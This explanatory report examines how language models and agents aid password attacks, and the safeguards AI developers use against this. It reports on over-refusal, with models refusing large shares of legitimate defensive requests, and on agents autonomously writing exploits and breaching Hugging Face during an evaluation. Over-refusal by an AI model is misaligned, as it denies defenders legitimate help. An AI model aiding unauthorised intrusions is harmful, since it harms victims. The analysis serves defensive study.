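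The number of servers compromised doesn't settle the question either. Underhill (2025), in *59K Servers Hacked in 48 Hours*, reports that in December 2025 an automated campaign compromised more than 59,000 similar servers in less than two days, whereas the 2026 campaign compromised 19,000 in ten days. The comparison is not entirely fair, because far more servers were probably still vulnerable in 2025, but it does show that the pace in 2026 was not unprecedented. AI may have reduced the effort or the number of people needed, but we can't tell from the totals.

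### Full autonomy and browser agents

Even after the six-hour campaign, Google said in September 2026 that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. It presumably did not count that campaign because humans did part of the work, including the first break-in and writing the agents' instructions. Google had also found a group with suspected links to China using Google's Gemini model to design a system that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. The group got no further than trying to build it.

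Google's assessment had changed by 16 November, when it published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the company had by then found an AI system that wrote and launched exploits with no human involvement. The system exploited flaws for which updates were already available, so it threatened organisations that had not installed them. This is a significant step for attacks on software, but it does not show that an agent has run a whole credential-stuffing or password-spraying campaign.

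A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser by reading pages, filling in forms and clicking buttons. In principle, an attacker could use one to try a leaked username and password on many unrelated sites without anyone having to write a program for each login page. None of the cases described here involved this.

The closest example is an operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which bots opened new accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces. The attacker paid commercial services to solve the CAPTCHAs and automated the identity checks. The bots did not try leaked passwords on existing accounts, and it isn't clear that a language model controlled the browsers.

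Cost would limit what browser agents could add to large attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent costs two cents per login attempt. Trying the million pairs in the earlier example would cost $20,000, or $10 for each of the 2,000 accounts opened at the imaginary shop. An ordinary program can make the same attempts for much less, so an agent would be a poor choice for a long list of consumer accounts. The cost matters less if an attacker has only a few logins and expects them to be valuable.

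An agent in a real browser might also look more like a person than a simple program does, which would make bot detection less reliable. A site that required a hardware key would still keep the agent out.

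## How much language models help low-skill attackers

Beginners could carry out credential stuffing long before language models existed, using a leaked list of usernames and passwords and someone else's program. A fair measure of uplift therefore compares beginners who have a model with beginners who have ready-made tools. Comparing them with beginners who have no help exaggerates the uplift.

### What a beginner could already do

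*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime came to need less skill. The small hacker communities of the 1980s mostly built their own tools. As the communities grew in the 1990s, newcomers started with tools that others had written and that they barely understood, and became known as "script kiddies". Sellers later found it more profitable to rent out tools with support included than to sell them. Some kinds of cybercrime now need only a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill.

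Suppose a beginner with no help opens no accounts at the imaginary shop. With a leaked list and a rented service, they open the 2,000 accounts of the earlier example. With a language model as well, they open 2,100. The model seems to be worth 2,100 accounts if the comparison is with nothing, but the uplift is only 100:

uplift = result with a model − result with the best alternative

The best alternative to a language model depends on the task. An attacker can probably find an existing program for a common type of login page, but may find nothing for an unusual system. In that case, a model could let an attack succeed that would otherwise fail.

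Anthropic considers the speed, scale and depth of attacks when it assesses uplift in its September 2026 report. If a model helped a beginner open the same 2,000 accounts in a day instead of a week, it would provide uplift in speed but not in the number of victims.

### The case that models replace skill and staff

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that AI lets people do difficult things without the skill they once needed, and calls today's systems "a universal adviser" for people who want to do harm. This is a stronger claim than saying that models write useful scripts. A ready-made program does only what its author planned for, and a beginner is stuck when it fails. A model can explain the error, rewrite the program or suggest another approach, and an agent can do all of this without being asked.

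Models can also replace staff. Anthropic argues that models have closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. One of its clearest examples is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) who used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. Apparently working alone, this person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable database of tens of millions of rows of personal data.

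Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level hacktivist into an advanced threat, but offers little evidence of how skilled the person was beforehand. The attacker also exploited an undocumented flaw, which is not typical of a beginner. The case is better evidence that one person can now do the work of a team than that an unskilled person can.

Some ready-made tools now have language models built in. According to Anthropic, anyone can download software that reproduces much of the system behind the 2025 espionage campaign, and several of the operations in the 2026 report used such software. For a beginner, one of these tools may be the best alternative to using a language model directly.

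### The case that models add little to the login itself

Even if language models help low-skill attackers with complicated intrusions, they may not help much with password attacks, because attempting a login was never the hard part. A reused password works regardless of the attacker's skill, and better guesses make little difference online unless the attacker tailors them to each person.

The best evidence for this view comes from criminals' own conversations. Hughes and colleagues studied how people in the cybercrime underground had taken up AI, using more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. Low-skill users found little use for AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Those who benefited were mostly skilled already, and used models where they would previously have pasted in someone else's code, checked for errors or looked something up.

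The researchers also think people overstate the importance of chatbots as hacking instructors. Newcomers value the friendships and sense of belonging they find in these communities as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot offers only the knowledge.

AI had made more difference to logistics and automation, particularly running large numbers of fake accounts and writing fraudulent messages. Hughes and colleagues point out that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because of the boring work of administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into money. A model that took over some of this work could increase the harm from credential stuffing without improving the login attempts themselves. In Amazon's firewall case, too, the models seem to have helped most after the attacker had logged in.

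The forum data end in 2025, so they don't cover the more capable agents of 2026. They may also underrepresent the people models help most, because a beginner who gets everything they need from a model has little reason to ask questions on a forum. The study focused on the underground, not on organised crime groups or governments.

The two sides disagree mainly about what happens when a beginner gets stuck. One expects a model to get them past the problem, while the other expects them to rent or copy something that already works, as they did before. Renting or copying seems more likely for an ordinary login page, and getting past the problem with a model seems more likely for an unfamiliar network.

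### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user did with Claude and matched the actions to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. The median user sought help with 16 techniques.

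They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The score adds these parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. In a hypothetical case with each part scored out of 10, a user might get 8 for threat, 7 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 15 out of 30. Adding keeps such cases visible to investigators, but it means the score measures how concerning a case is, not how much harm the person did.

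The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most users were low risk in the first period and medium risk in the second, so the increase was largely a shift from low to medium risk.

Credential stuffing was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk users. The highest-risk users stood out for what they did inside networks they had already entered. The 54 who used Claude to help them move from one computer to another had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. This is consistent with models mattering more after the login than during it. But such activity may itself raise the score, which would explain part of the difference. Claude may also have helped with stuffing, even though asking for that help was a poor indicator of how dangerous a user was.

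#### Skill and risk

Guru and colleagues also rated each user's technical skill, which correlated weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). Differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The least-skilled users had help with about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled with about 20, according to ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors*.

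The researchers conclude that the people who get the most uplift are not necessarily the most skilled. That may be true, but errors in rating skill would also weaken any correlation between skill and uplift. Investigators had to judge people's skill largely from what they did with a model, which can make a beginner look competent.

The choice of accounts could also make skill and risk appear less closely related than they are. Anthropic is more likely to notice someone who is skilled or doing something dangerous than someone who is neither, so the sample may be missing many unskilled people who pose little risk.

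Above all, the correlation doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what these people would have done without Claude.

#### What could explain the rise

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase from 33% to 56% in the share of users at medium risk or higher. There were about 49 such users for every 100 at low risk in the first period, and about 127 in the second. For better detection alone to explain the increase, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.6 times as good at finding the riskier users, relative to low-risk users. That is a big improvement for six months, so detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but the study gives no detection rates to check this.

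The models also improved during the year. The score includes the model's contribution, so someone who made the same request in both periods could have scored higher in the second because Claude did more of the work. The person really would be able to do more, but the higher score wouldn't mean that Claude had attracted more dangerous people.

Despite the rise, the most common techniques stayed much the same, and moving between computers accounted for only 0.7% of all observations. In its shorter summary of the study, Anthropic says attackers are using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Guru and colleagues did find 8.9% more use of Claude to list the accounts inside a network, and 8.6% less use for phishing.

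The sample comes only from Anthropic, which designed the score, chose the accounts and sells the model. It includes only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, and it leaves out attackers who used other companies' models or ran a model on their own computers. The 56% is therefore not an estimate for attackers in general.

Anthropic supplied 11 months of data from the same research for the annual breach report from the telecommunications company Verizon, so that report is not independent support. TechTarget says that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in that analysis involved uncommon techniques. Attackers mostly asked for help with things that other people already knew how to do, so many of them probably had an alternative to the model.

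### Trials with novices

A trial can provide the comparison that the banned accounts lack by giving only some participants a model. Participants usually attack practice systems in exercises called "capture the flag".

#### Meta's trial in 2024

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested 62 Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in breaking into systems, and the other half had technical jobs but were not security specialists. Each person spent an hour on one challenge without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B. They could use search engines in the first hour, which made the comparison more realistic than if they had worked without any help.

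The non-specialists completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could easily have been due to chance. No non-specialist finished a whole challenge.

Everyone used the model second, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Other problems could have hidden a benefit. Some people were short of time in the second hour, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the researchers to have complete ones.

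When Llama worked alone, none of its attempts to exploit a software flaw succeeded in 85 test runs. Models have since become far better at this, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

#### Trials of 2025 models

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight kinds of task that a script kiddie might realistically attempt. Some had code written by models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Over 101 attempts, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They did better in seven of the eight kinds of task.

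A second analysis compared the groups task by task and was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than a person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the code may have made no difference. Eight tasks may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap with the top performers. Part of this gain could be chance, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

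The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a larger trial from the American research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants, chosen at random, had access to leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The trial included three complete attacks of differing difficulty.

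Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and five points higher for people with technical backgrounds, but the trial's estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant. A trial this size can miss substantial effects. For example, if each group had 40 novices and 20% finished without AI, a rise to 38% with AI would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

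Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every step. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference was not significant either. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, so the study measured the uplift from models with their safeguards in place.

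#### How quickly the results aged

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND soon repeated the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of the human participants. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. People in the original trial had failed the harder challenges after as long as eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and occasionally had to deal with a process that had stopped responding.

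This is the strongest experimental evidence that models can replace skill. A novice using a chatbot has to understand the advice, carry it out and recognise when it has gone wrong, whereas an agent does most of this itself. Sperisen and colleagues changed both the model and how it was used, so the retest can't show how much each change contributed.

The researchers ran the agent themselves, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that anyone able to install it could do the same. In one case, a model saved time by building on what an earlier model had already done to the target. Nobody was defending the practice systems, whereas a real security team might have noticed the agent and shut it out.

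Models have improved further since then. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built. Trials of 2025 chatbots are therefore weak evidence of the most a novice could achieve today.

However, agents have not helped every beginner. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Agents made experienced teams more productive, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. The competition wasn't a randomised trial, so teams that chose to use agents may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. The result still suggests that beginners may not notice when an agent makes a mistake.

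#### No direct test of password attacks

None of the tasks named in these trials is password guessing, password spraying or credential stuffing. Wan and colleagues' tasks were exploring a network, finding a flaw, exploiting it and gaining further access. Aguirre and colleagues' challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. Che and colleagues describe their eight tasks only in general terms. How much a model helps a novice with a password attack therefore remains unmeasured.

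The gains in these trials probably overstate how much a model would help a beginner with credential stuffing. Exploiting an unfamiliar flaw requires judgement that beginners lack, so a model can add a lot. Credential stuffing requires a list of stolen logins and a program to try them, and beginners can already get both. An agent that solved RAND's challenges could presumably manage stuffing too, but many of the beginners it would replace could also do it themselves.

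A fair test of how much a model helps beginners would use an imitation site with invented accounts. One group would have ready-made software, and the other would have the same software and a model. Otherwise, the results would overstate the model's contribution by including what beginners could already do with rented software.

### How lower costs change the choice of targets

Even a model that opens no more accounts at any one site can make more sites worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues use a simple formula for attackers who want money:

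value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing it

Some attacks, such as brute force against a chosen account, put a lot of effort into one valuable target. Others, such as credential stuffing, put little effort into each of many targets. Small targets have been relatively safe because the work of preparing an attack doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of users. Software with 10,000 users probably takes less work to attack than software with ten million, but not a thousand times less.

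Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the cases in its September 2026 report. AI reduces the labour and skill each campaign needs but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were not worth the trouble become profitable. The company expects this to encourage more attacks, with less human attention to each.

Suppose the accounts at a small shop contain $200 worth of loot in total. Preparation might include adapting a program to the shop's unusual login page and working out what its accounts contain. The table compares the attacker's profit when that work costs $1,000 with the profit when a model reduces the cost to $50:

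| Target | Profit if preparation costs $1,000 | Profit if preparation costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Small shop with $200 of loot | −$800 | $150 |
| The same shop when a second factor stops every attempt | −$1,000 | −$50 |
| Large shop with $100,000 of loot | $99,000 | $99,950 |

The large shop was already worth attacking, and the model increases the profit there by less than 1%. The small shop becomes worth attacking only with the model's help. If there were 1,000 shops like it, an attacker who could prepare each attack for $50 would make $150,000 in total.

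The size of this effect depends on what the attacker would have paid without the model. If a rented service would have done the same preparation for $60, the small shop was already profitable to attack, and the model saves the attacker $10 rather than $950. Cheap services probably exist for the most common kinds of login page. The cost argument is more convincing for unusual sites, where nobody has built a tool because too few people would pay for it.

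Carlini and colleagues wrote about capable criminal groups, but their argument extends to beginners if skill counts as one of the costs of an attack, because someone who can't do the preparation has to learn how or pay for it. Carlini and colleagues also assume that attackers can tolerate mistakes. If a model fails at one shop in ten, the attacker loses about a tenth of the income.

The researchers go further than Anthropic by arguing that models can also raise the profit per victim. They tested this on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A conventional search program found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct. The search program cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100. The researchers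 calculated that the extra expense would pay off if each password was worth more than 40 cents. Model prices have fallen a great deal since that 2025 test. An attacker who gets into one email account could use such a search to find passwords for other accounts.

Profits may fall if many attackers do the same thing. Attackers who target the same small shops compete for the same accounts, and a larger supply of stolen logins lowers the price of each one. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that this kind of saturation was already limiting new harms from AI.

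Falling costs also mean that a partial defence deters fewer attackers. Suppose 90% of the small shop's customers have a second factor that fails 1.44% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the money is spread evenly across accounts, the attacker can reach about $23 of the $200, and loses money when preparation costs $50. If preparation cost only $10, the attack would be profitable again, almost entirely because of the 10% of customers with no second factor. If the shop required a second factor for every customer, the attacker could expect about $3 and would lose money even at $10.

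## What AI developers do to prevent this use

AI developers can train models to refuse requests for help with password attacks. They can also block such requests and ban the people who make them. But they have difficulty telling attackers from security professionals, who often need the same help.

Suppose someone asks a language model for a script that tries a list of username and password pairs on a website and records which ones work. The imaginary shop may have hired this person to find customers who reused their hiking forum password, so that it can reset those passwords before an attacker tries them. The person may instead be the attacker, who would need the same script and might word the request the same way. The difference is whether the shop has given permission, and claiming to have permission doesn't prove it, because an attacker can make the same claim.

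Such requests are called dual-use because they can serve defence or attack. Refusing them all would also deny help to defenders, and *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that overly restrictive policies can make a model much less valuable to them. Developers therefore combine several safeguards that draw on different information:

| Safeguard | What the developer can see | What remains unknown |
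|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and classifiers | The conversation | Whether the site's owner has given permission |
| Account review | Many requests from one account | What the user does elsewhere, and whether someone has stolen the account |
| Shared intelligence | Traces of attacks that others have found | Attacks that nobody has noticed |
| Verified access | Who the user is and what work they do | Whether each later test has permission |

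### What the usage rules cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google prohibit attacks on other people's systems, but their general usage rules don't name brute force, password spraying or credential stuffing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the most specific of the three, bans gaining unauthorised access, bypassing authentication without permission, and creating automated tools to compromise many systems. It allows security testing on the user's own systems, on other systems with the owner's authorisation, or within an authorised programme that invites outsiders to report flaws.

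OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Security professionals must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy before they get special access. This policy covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans phishing, malware and the abuse of other people's services. It doesn't mention unauthorised access, though its ban on illegal activities would cover most break-ins.

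In its description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, Anthropic lists "credential attacks (brute force, spraying, stuffing, theft)" as high-risk dual use. The same category includes penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic says that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. It intends to block these activities on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

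### Refusals and classifiers

To teach a model to refuse requests, a developer typically writes a detailed policy and trains the model on examples based on it. OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. A request for a login-testing script is harder to handle because it may contain nothing clearly malicious.

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and can block ones the model would have answered. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 divide cybersecurity requests into four categories. The company intends to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual use. It intends to allow benign uses, such as analysing logs and discussing widely known security practices. A shop employee could therefore get help finding credential stuffing in login records, but probably not help testing customers' passwords.

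Low-risk dual use, such as identifying publicly accessible systems, falls between these. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than earlier models.

Widening the classifier's margin can block many more legitimate requests, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 10,000 security requests come from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 80 of those and 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. With a wide margin, it blocks 95 of the attackers' requests and 30% of the others, or 2,970. The wide margin stops 15 more malicious requests but also blocks 2,475 more legitimate requests from defenders.

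### Account review, bans and shared intelligence

Developers also review an account's activity over time, because a single request for a login-testing script reveals little about the user's intent. It is much more suspicious if the same user later asks for help sorting thousands of working logins by resale value.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the checks on businesses that build the company's most cyber-capable models into their own software. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access. If the business gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can appeal, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may sometimes flag legitimate security work.

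Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict repeat offenders.

A ban also gives the developer a record of what the attacker was trying to do. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic used its study of 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers. Anthropic also shares technical traces and information about attackers' methods with partners in government and industry. Nimmo (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and shared findings with partners where appropriate. That total includes scams and covert influence operations, so the number of hacking groups is smaller.

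Sharing information matters because each AI developer sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different steps, as the attacker in Amazon's firewall case did. The steps each developer sees could look harmless on their own.

### Verified access for security professionals

Verified access deals with the dual-use problem more directly. The developer checks who someone is and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for them.

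OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red adds specialised cybersecurity models and covers authorised penetration testing, so a test of the shop's login page would probably need Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must verify their identity and use a hardware key. Businesses can apply for either tier.

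Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their security work, provide details for verification and confirm that they meet the tier's security requirements. Individuals can get only Defense Access. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access. The company normally retains participants' data to monitor for misuse.

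Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program is for organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google checks each organisation's background and record of ethical operations. Participating organisations may give access only to their internal security teams, must track its use and may not share or resell it.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. When OpenAI expanded an earlier version of its programme in May 2026, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) stated that safeguards would still block credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems. But the developer has to trust a verified user to stay within the permission a client has given.

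OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much difference the tiers make. The company measured how often its models completed advanced security requests, including some about bypassing authentication:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
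| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the separate screening system but left the model's training unchanged. The small rise from 1.5% to 2.0% suggests that nearly all the blocking of these requests came from trained refusals. OpenAI ran the test itself. It covered only advanced work, so it doesn't show how often Blue helps with everyday defence.

### How often models refuse

Early tests mostly measured whether models refused harmful requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 public sets of malicious-code requests from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI reported in 2025 that codex-1, an earlier coding model, refused 97% of requests in a large, computer-generated test on malware and 98% in a smaller one written by experts. But a model that refused everything would score 100% on a test of only harmful requests, so a useful evaluation must also include legitimate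 ones.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts, all of them legitimate requests, from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Evasive answers and answers too general to be useful counted as refusals. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3.

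The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure, and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorisation or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated such statements as signs of deception, since attackers falsely claim the same things. This is a good reason to check authorisation outside the conversation, as verified-access programmes try to do. But the models are two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models behave.

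In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in November on both safe and risky requests. They built 430 tasks around known software flaws and divided each into three requests. The first asked the model to explain the flaw, the second to demonstrate that it was real, and the third to turn it into a working attack. They classed all requests for explanations as safe and all requests for attacks as risky.

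The demonstrations were the dual-use cases. Three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to a usable attack, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as risky. To check the scale, the researchers gave some of the demonstrations to two models and asked for working attacks. With a demonstration rated 4, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27.

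Five of the seven closed models, which are available only through a company's service, refused every risky request but also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. The other two closed models helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rarely refused. On tasks where the researchers could check the result, these models succeeded at 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones.

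Some of this difficulty comes from the requests themselves. In almost 18% of the researchers' pairwise comparisons of ratings, the two experts disagreed about whether a demonstration was safe or risky. A model that agreed with one expert on every demonstration would therefore still disagree with another on some.

Refusing safe requests can harm defenders. Saebo and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. Leading models then refused to help with critical defensive work, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that many defenders had faced frequent refusals.

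These studies don't give a separate refusal rate for password attacks. Saebo and colleagues' tasks all concern software flaws. Campbell and colleagues include managing credentials as one of eight categories but don't single out requests to test logins.

### Stolen keys and open-weight models

Software that uses a commercial model sends a secret key to identify the customer's account. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the activity appears under the customer's account. The model's developer then has the same problem as the shop when someone logs in with Carla's password, because a correct credential doesn't prove that the person using it is the customer.

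Anthropic reported in September 2026 that attackers had stolen AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such theft can mislead investigators, and banning the account would cut off an innocent customer. Developers can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses a model, much as risk scoring does for logins.

AI developers can also make keys less useful to an attacker who steals them. Anthropic has given Defense Access users until 15 December 2026 to stop using these keys, and until then each key expires after seven days, so an attacker could use a stolen one for a week at most. OpenAI accepts requests to its most capable cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from internet addresses that the customer has registered.

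Misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent. Someone who runs one on their own computers has no account with its developer, so the developer can't see their requests or ban them. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group with links to China, of breaking into organisations' cloud systems and running an open-weight model there. The victims' cloud provider might notice the extra computing, but the model's developer wouldn't.

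Developers argue that monitoring and bans are still worthwhile because they disrupt operations and yield intelligence. A banned attacker has to find another account or model and may lose time in the middle of an attack. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in each case in its September report and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in the hacking cases, and says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have pushed attackers towards Anthropic's less capable models, but the company can count only the misuse it detects, and Fable 5 was new when the report's coverage ended in August.

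The delay caused by a ban probably matters less for password attacks, which ready-made programs can carry out, than for complicated intrusions. The delay is also hard to measure, because a banned user who returns under another name looks like a new one.
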